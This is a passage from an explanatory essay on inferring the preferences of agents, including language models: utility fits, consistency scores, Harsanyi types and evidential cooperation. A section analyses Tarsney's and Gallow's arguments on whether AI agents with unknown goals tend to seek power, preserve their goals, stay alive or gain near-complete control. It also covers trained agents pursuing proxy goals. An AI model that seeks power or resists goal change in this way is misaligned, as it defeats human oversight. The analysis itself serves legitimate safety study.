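| Second order | 60% | 40% | 90% | A, C, B |
| Average | 75% | 65% | 65% | A, B, C |

The model gives the averaged ranking in neither order. Mazeika and colleagues also average over both orders, so a utility function that fits their averages well might not describe the model's answers in either order. Their 92% is still meaningful, because random answers didn't produce similar success on new pairs, but it reflects only which option the model favours, not how often. A bell-curve model is one kind of mixture of rankings, so it can't exactly fit frequencies that fail the third standard, even if it predicts every majority choice.

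### Greed or poor planning

All these tests treat a model's choice as a sign, perhaps a noisy one, of what it prefers. In October 2026, Abels, Fernández Domingos and Lenaerts tried to estimate preferences and mistakes together in *Jointly Modeling Preferences and Imperfect Decision-Making in Large Language Models*. The models they tested played three games in which private gain can conflict with the common good. Players contribute to a shared fund in the first game, must avert a shared risk in the second, and draw on a resource they can exhaust in the third.

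Suppose a player can take 10 fish now and leave none, or take 6 now and 6 next year. A greedy player who planned ahead would choose the second option, since 12 fish are better than 10. An impatient player with a discount factor of 0.5 values that option at only 6 + 0.5 × 6 = 9, and so takes the 10. An observer who assumes perfect planning would misread this impatience as a peculiar set of values.

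Abels and colleagues' utility function weights the player's own payoff, other players' payoffs, inequality and the environment. Their behavioural model adds a discount factor, a chance of looking only one step ahead, a tendency to repeat the last action, and random lapses. They fit both to the choices at once, which predicted new choices better than assuming optimal planning did. What they learned from one game also helped predict choices in the others.

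They also estimated the same preferences from 15 standard questionnaires and choice tasks, but those estimates didn't consistently predict how the models played the games. This supports the critics who doubted that stated preferences predict actions, although the games are simulations.

The researchers had told the models what to value, using 24 descriptions of characters with different priorities, and could therefore check their estimates against those instructions. The inferred weights matched the broad priorities in the descriptions, with differences between models and games. This is evidence that the method can recover instructed goals, but weaker evidence about what a model values when nobody has assigned it a character. The estimates also depend on assumptions about which kinds of mistake are possible and how the other player will behave.

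### Training for consistency, and what it leaves out

In February 2026, Andrews proposed turning consistency tests into scores for evaluating or training models, and he revised the proposal in August. A program generates bets, shopping budgets or investments, collects a model's answers and calculates how inconsistent they are, so nobody has to supply correct answers. The scores are based on de Finetti's theorem for probabilities, Afriat's for purchases, and Echenique and Saito's for choices under uncertainty. Each theorem gives necessary and sufficient conditions, so a model with a perfect score has passed every test of that kind of rationality that its answers allow.

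Andrews proposes a new score for the third theorem. One payoff counts as larger than another only if it is still larger after being multiplied by a fraction e, and the score is the highest e at which the choices pass. Vera's choices between rain and dry tickets failed because of two comparisons, 3 tickets against 2 and 8 against 6. At e = 0.75 the second comparison no longer counts, because 0.75 × 8 is exactly 6, so her choices pass. Her score is therefore 0.75 and her penalty 0.25, although her efficiency index was a perfect 1.

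Andrews knew of no study that had applied this third test to language models. For Afriat's test, he cites 2023 work in which GPT-3.5 had an average efficiency index above 0.997. The budgets in that work involved only two goods, and tests with more goods could be harder to pass. He would also describe the same problem in several ways and penalise a model whose answers depend on the description. But he would keep the model in one role for each batch of questions, since its answers as a cautious adviser needn't match its answers as a bold one.

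Some evidence suggests that consistency is useful. In 2025 work that Andrews cites, models with more consistent forecasts also made more accurate ones. But he stresses that consistency isn't enough, because a model with a perfect consistency score may still have a terrible objective or absurd beliefs. A model that always counted ten American lives as equal to one Japanese life would receive no penalty. If another model gave that rate under one wording of the question and valued the lives equally under another, training for consistency could settle it on either answer, and both would receive the same score.

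Someone therefore has to choose the objective separately. Buchanan and Foster trained an open model to adopt levels of risk aversion they had chosen, and its choices matched them closely. Mazeika and colleagues trained Llama 3.1 8B on the votes of a simulated citizens' assembly, which raised its agreement with the assembly's majority on new questions from 73.2% to 90.6%. A larger Llama model played the citizens, so even this target depended on how well one language model could represent what people want.

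## How to reason about agents whose choices have not been observed

If nobody has seen an agent choose, we can infer almost nothing about it from the consistency of its preferences alone. Gallow shows in *Instrumental Divergence* (2024) that if two acts differ in their expected consequences, infinitely many utility functions favour one of them and infinitely many favour the other. To predict what the agent will choose, an observer needs a probability distribution over its possible utility functions.

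### Harsanyi's types

Iris is thinking of opening a bakery in a village where Otto already has one. Otto has to print his price list before he finds out whether she will. If he is practical, he will keep his prices as they are, because cutting them would lose him money. If he is proud, he will cut them, because he can't bear to be undersold. Opening has a utility of 4 for Iris if he keeps his prices and −6 if he cuts them, and staying out has a utility of 0. If c is the chance that Otto is proud, opening has an expected utility of

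4 × (1 − c) − 6 × c = 4 − 10c,

so she should open if c is below 40%.

The problem gets harder if Otto's best move depends on Iris's. A wary Otto might cut his prices only if he expects Iris to open. She would then need to know what he believes about her, which includes what he thinks she believes about him, and so on without end. In 1967 John Harsanyi stopped this regress by giving each player a *type*, which includes the player's beliefs and utilities. In the usual version, all players start from the same probability distribution over combinations of types. Each then learns only her own type and updates her beliefs about the others' types. An equilibrium gives every type a plan that is best for it, given the other players' plans.

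Suppose bakers in the region tend to resemble their neighbours. There is a 35% chance that Iris and Otto are both proud, a 35% chance that both are practical, and a 15% chance of each mixed pair. If Iris is practical, she puts the chance that Otto is proud at 15/50, or 30%, and opens. If she is proud, she puts it at 70% and stays out, although the bakery would be worth the same to her either way. An observer who knows her type but has never seen her choose can therefore predict what she will do. Swapping the 35% and the 15% would reverse both predictions.

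### Would an agent with unknown goals seek power?

In 2012 the philosopher Nick Bostrom argued that some things, such as staying alive and acquiring resources, are useful for almost any final goal. As the computer scientist Stuart Russell put it, "you can't fetch coffee if you're dead". Some researchers have concluded that, even without knowing anything about an AI system's goals, we can expect that it will probably seek power. Alexander Turner and colleagues proved a version of this in 2021. *The Alignment Problem from a Deep Learning Perspective* (2022) explains that they defined a state's power as its average value across many reward functions, and showed that the best policies for randomly chosen reward functions tend to lead to high-power states.

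Tarsney (2025), in *Will artificial agents pursue power by default?*, drops the assumption that the agent is collecting rewards step by step. His agent moves through a finite tree of choices and chance events and maximises the expected utility of the outcome it finally reaches. At each point in the tree, there is a set of lotteries that it could still bring about. It has more power when this set is wider. We don't know its utility function, so Tarsney treats the function as a random draw from a distribution that meets three conditions:

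- Swapping the utilities of any outcomes makes a utility function neither more nor less likely.
- Every region of possible utility functions has some probability.
- The agent is almost certain not to be indifferent between all outcomes.

He then compares four meanings of "wider".

| Position X gives more power than position Y if | A random agent choosing between them |
|---|---|
| X offers every lottery that Y offers, and others too | is more likely to choose X |
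| X offers every lottery that Y offers, with room to adjust each one in every direction | is almost certain to choose X |
| X would offer all of Y's lotteries and more if we relabelled the outcomes | is at least as likely to choose X |
| X would offer all of Y's lotteries, with room in every direction, if we relabelled the outcomes | is more likely to choose X |

A traveller can choose either a ticket to Cardiff or a voucher for Cardiff or Bangkok. We don't know her tastes, except that she never ranks two cities equally, and we treat each city on offer as equally likely to be her favourite. There is a 50% chance that she prefers Bangkok and takes the voucher. If she prefers Cardiff, the ticket and the voucher are equally good to her and she picks one at random, so her overall chance of taking the voucher is 75%. If the ticket is to Amsterdam instead, the voucher no longer includes the ticket's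 destination, though it would if we swapped the labels "Amsterdam" and "Cardiff". Her chance of taking the voucher is then two in three, because it includes two of the three cities.

Now suppose she can choose between a raffle with equal chances of all three cities and a voucher for any one of them. She is almost certain to take the voucher, since it lets her choose the city she likes best, whichever that is. She would even accept a small enough risk of something bad to get it.

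Tarsney argues that staying alive usually fits the first two rows of the table, because a surviving agent could do nothing and so get roughly the outcome that would have occurred if it had not survived. Free information fits the first row unless the information is useless, since the agent can always ignore it.

Most real choices open some possibilities and close others. Tarsney proves that no measure of power can both rank every pair of positions and predict what random agents will do. Suppose there are ten outcomes, and the agent can either rule one out or make one more likely. Some agents are easy to please and assign utility 0 to one outcome and 1 to the rest, while others are hard to please and assign 1 to one outcome and 0 to the rest.

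| | Easy to please | Hard to please |
|---|---|---|
| Rule out one outcome, leaving the other nine equally likely | 1 | 0.11 |
| Raise one outcome to 25%, leaving the other nine equally likely | 0.92 | 0.25 |

A distribution made up almost entirely of either kind of agent can meet all three conditions, so we need to know something about how goals are distributed to predict the choice. The exception is an agent that could gain nearly complete control over what happens. Almost any agent would find that attractive, unless it already expected to do very well or would lose a lot by trying. Tarsney thinks his results are much less informative about agents with many rivals, for whom seeking power is risky and rules out some good outcomes.

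### A different spread of goals

Gallow reaches a more sceptical conclusion from different assumptions. In his analysis, a complete description of an outcome includes what the agent did to bring it about. He assumes that our expectation of how much the agent wants an outcome is the same for every outcome, and that the agent is as likely to want an outcome more than we expect as to want it less by the same amount. He also assumes that we learn nothing about how much the agent wants one outcome from learning how much it wants another.

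In a single choice between two acts, such an agent is equally likely to prefer either, even if the acts are seizing a power station and dancing. With three or more acts, some become more likely than others. If we also assume that the strength of each desire follows the same bell curve, the agent favours acts that leave less to chance. An act that could lead to any of four outcomes averages the agent's desires for all four, so it is somewhat less likely to be the best or the worst option than an act with a certain outcome. If one act has a certain outcome, another has two equally likely outcomes and a third has four, the agent chooses them 38%, 33% and 29% of the time, respectively.

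Gallow also finds a bias towards acts that lead to more choices. Suppose a different prize is on offer on each of five days, and the agent can take only one. It will probably want one of the last four most, so it waits on the first day 80% of the time. For similar reasons, it tends to preserve its desires, because changing them might stop it from choosing what it now wants. (*A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (2025) disputes that instrumental rationality requires an agent to preserve its goals.)

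But a bias towards more choices can lead an agent to risk its survival. Suppose an agent can take a safe option, which ends the game, or play Russian roulette and face the same choice again if it lives. Many plans begin with a round of roulette and only one begins with the safe option, so a random agent that can commit to a plan will probably play. Gallow adds that having power may be useful even when pursuing it is irrational. Being a billionaire would help most people get what they want, but few try to become one, because it would take too much time and might not work.

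Tarsney's and Gallow's assumptions lead to different predictions about the traveller's raffle. For Tarsney, Cardiff is the same outcome whether the traveller gets there by raffle or by voucher, so she is almost certain to take the voucher. On Gallow's assumptions, with the bell curve, these are two outcomes and her desires for them are unrelated, so she takes the voucher about 81% of the time.

Gallow has a good reason to include the agent's acts in the description. A machine that wants to calculate the digits of π may not want to stop and gather resources first. But its desires for similar outcomes are probably related. If an agent wants paperclips, it will probably want them about as much whichever button it pressed to get them. The more closely its desires for the two versions of each outcome match, the closer the 81% gets to certainty. Tarsney concedes that an agent might dislike seeking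 power in itself, so no choice is ever certain. But he thinks that if we know nothing about its goals, we should consider such a dislike no more likely than a liking, and the general tendency might then survive.

His own symmetry condition has a weakness that the cube factory already illustrated. It treats all outcomes alike, so it gives a definite prediction only after somebody has decided which outcomes to list. The traveller preferred a voucher for Cardiff or Bangkok to a ticket to Amsterdam two times in three. If we list three Amsterdam hotels as separate outcomes and let her choose between them, the voucher covers only two of the five outcomes, and she prefers it two times in five.

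Neither analysis establishes how the goals of real AI systems are distributed, and Tarsney does not claim that they will be even roughly random. *Instrumental convergence and power-seeking* (2026) interprets Gallow's work as showing that arguments for dangerous power-seeking need substantive assumptions about what the agents are like and what motivates them. That seems right, except perhaps when an agent could gain nearly complete control.

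### What distant strangers might value

The cognitive scientist Douglas Hofstadter described a game in which 20 people decide separately whether to give every other player $2 or keep $5. Each of them gets $38 if they all give and $5 if they all keep. But whatever the others do, a player gets $5 more by keeping. If the players know that they think alike, one player's decision to give is evidence that the others will give too. *Multiverse-wide Cooperation via Correlated Decision Making* (Oesterheld, 2017) argues that a player should take this evidence into account. Many philosophers disagree, because the player's choice doesn't *cause* the others to give.

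Oesterheld applies the idea to agents in parts of the universe so distant that we could never communicate with them. If the universe is large enough, some of them probably reason as we do. Helping them achieve what they value, when we would give up little to do so, would give us evidence that they are doing the same for us. To do this, we must estimate their values without observing them. The only relevant values are those about things in our part of the universe that we can affect.

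Almost all of these agents would be evolved beings or their descendants, including machines. Oesterheld therefore suggests starting with human values and asking which of them evolution would also favour elsewhere. Many evolved agents probably care about others who can return a favour, but very few care about the Bible or the United States.

Oesterheld also looks for evidence about how people value distant things. In 2013 Paul Bain and colleagues asked people to imagine society in 2050 after changes such as the legalisation of cannabis. People's support for a change depended most reliably on whether they thought it would make others more caring and moral, and less on its expected effects on crime or the economy. Oesterheld treats this as an illustration, since the finding might not hold up or apply to alien civilisations.

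People who already accept Oesterheld's kind of reasoning might be a better sample, but there are few of them. In surveys of LessWrong, an online community interested in rationality, members who accepted this sort of reasoning in a related puzzle outnumbered those who rejected it by about ten to one. Members were also mostly liberal and unusually concerned about animals. These values might go with the reasoning everywhere, or they might reflect the history of one community. Oesterheld compares early supporters of an idea to computer users in 1970, who were very different from the average computer user today.

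Agents might also want us to act on the values they would have after learning more. Someone who asks for a glass of water doesn't want it if the water is poisoned. It is harder to say what someone would value after hearing every moral argument, because even philosophers' judgments depend on the order in which they consider cases. We may also imagine that others would come to agree with us. Oesterheld, who worries about the suffering of wild animals, is tempted to think that conservationists would change their minds if they knew more about it, but they might think that he would change his if he spent more time admiring nature. He would correct each agent's values in the way that agent wants, but admits that we can hardly find out what that is.

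Oesterheld argues that knowing little about other agents' values doesn't justify promoting only our own, because we don't know how common our own values are either. People on Earth already value many different things, so nobody has reason to assume that theirs are the most widespread. He recommends favouring aims that many agents could share, such as welfare, over loyalty to particular groups, and making sure that better-informed successors can work out the rest. This answers the objection that our own values deserve special treatment, but it doesn't tell us how much weight to give other values.

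### How belief in other types affects cooperation

Treutlein (2023), in *Modeling evidential cooperation in large worlds*, describes the same proposal using Harsanyi's types. A type consists of an agent's values and circumstances. If there are n players and the effects of their actions simply add up, the expected utility of a player of type t is

what she does for herself + (n − 1) × the sum over all types s of [chance that another player has type s × what a player of type s does for type t].

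When n is large, what she does for herself hardly matters.

In one of Treutlein's examples, each player is one of two types and either shares or acts selfishly. A player who shares gives 2 units of utility to every player, including herself. A player who acts selfishly gives 3 to everyone of her own type, including herself, and nothing to the other type. Suppose each other player is equally likely to be of either type, and all players will make the same choice. With two players, sharing gives each 2 + 2 = 4 and selfishness gives an expected 3 + ½ × 3 = 4.5, so they should be selfish. With eleven players, sharing gives each 11 × 2 = 22 and selfishness gives an expected 3 + 10 × 1.5 = 18, so they should share.

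The answer also depends on the prior probability, b, that a stranger is of the other type. Sharing yields 2 units per stranger and selfishness yields 3 × (1 − b), so among many players sharing is better only if b is above one third. If both types think that a quarter of strangers differ from them, neither should share. People who assume that strangers resemble them will therefore miss some of the gains from cooperation, and people who exaggerate the differences may make sacrifices that gain them nothing.

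Treutlein also considers agents who can divide their resources between the two types' goals. If utility rises with the square root of resources, the gains from cooperation are roughly proportional to the square of b, so halving b leaves about a quarter of them. If utility is logarithmic, the gains shrink more slowly as b falls.

The model assumes that everyone starts from the same prior, although agents who have never been in contact may have no reason to. They must also settle on the same compromise without talking. Treutlein shows that everyone must maximise the same weighted sum of utilities if the compromise is to be one that can't be improved for some agents without making others worse off. But preferences don't provide a common scale for different agents' utilities, just as they didn't for Ana and Ben. One way to create a scale is to rescale the utility functions so that they all vary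 equally. The resulting compromise can leave some agents worse off than if nobody had cooperated.

Treutlein prefers a solution by the mathematician John Nash, which maximises the product of the players' gains over what they would get without an agreement. The scale used for each player's utilities doesn't affect the result. However, these agents never bargain, so it isn't clear what "without an agreement" means. They might pursue their own goals or act to strengthen their bargaining position. A subgroup could also sometimes do better by making its own compromise.

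Treutlein's concept of equilibrium doesn't narrow the options much either. It allows players' choices to be evidence about one another, so any outcome that everyone prefers to the selfish equilibrium also counts as an equilibrium. A player could know everyone's values and still not know which of these outcomes to aim for.

### Where a prior can come from

Suppose a company has trained a delivery robot by rewarding it for every parcel it brings to the right address. By chance, the right address always had a blue door during training, and no other door was blue. Nobody has yet seen the robot on a street where the right door might be red. The company could base its prior over the robot's goals on how it trained the robot, on how similar robots behave, or on which goals are simplest.

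The robot's training suggests that it wants to deliver parcels, but it may have learned to look for blue doors instead. Levine (2026), in *Math for AI Safety*, points out that trained agents often don't adopt their reward as their goal, especially when conditions change, and that we have no theory to predict an agent's goals from its training. What evolution selects for is, alone, an equally unreliable guide to an agent's goals. Evolution favoured humans who spread their genes, but as Oesterheld notes, many people care about others for their own sake.

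Similar robots are better evidence if someone has watched them on varied streets. Ten earlier robots add very little evidence if they trained on the same streets as this one and nobody has seen them anywhere else. Records can also mislead if the company withdrew the robots that behaved oddly and kept data only on the rest. Oesterheld's human sample has both problems, since all humans share one evolutionary history and the people who have taken up his idea so far are unusual.

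Favouring simpler goals means choosing "go to blue doors" over "bring each parcel to the right address". That may be correct for this robot, but it would be a poor rule for people. Oesterheld expects evolved values to be messy, because different preferences evolved separately to solve different problems. Strongly favouring simple goals would therefore give too little weight to agents like us. Armstrong and Mindermann also showed that explaining an agent's behaviour by saying it wants something is about as simple as explaining it by saying it wants the opposite.

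On a street like those in training, the robot will probably go to the correct door whether it wants to deliver parcels or to find blue doors. The company would learn more by sending it to a street where the parcel is for a house with a red door and the house opposite has a blue one.
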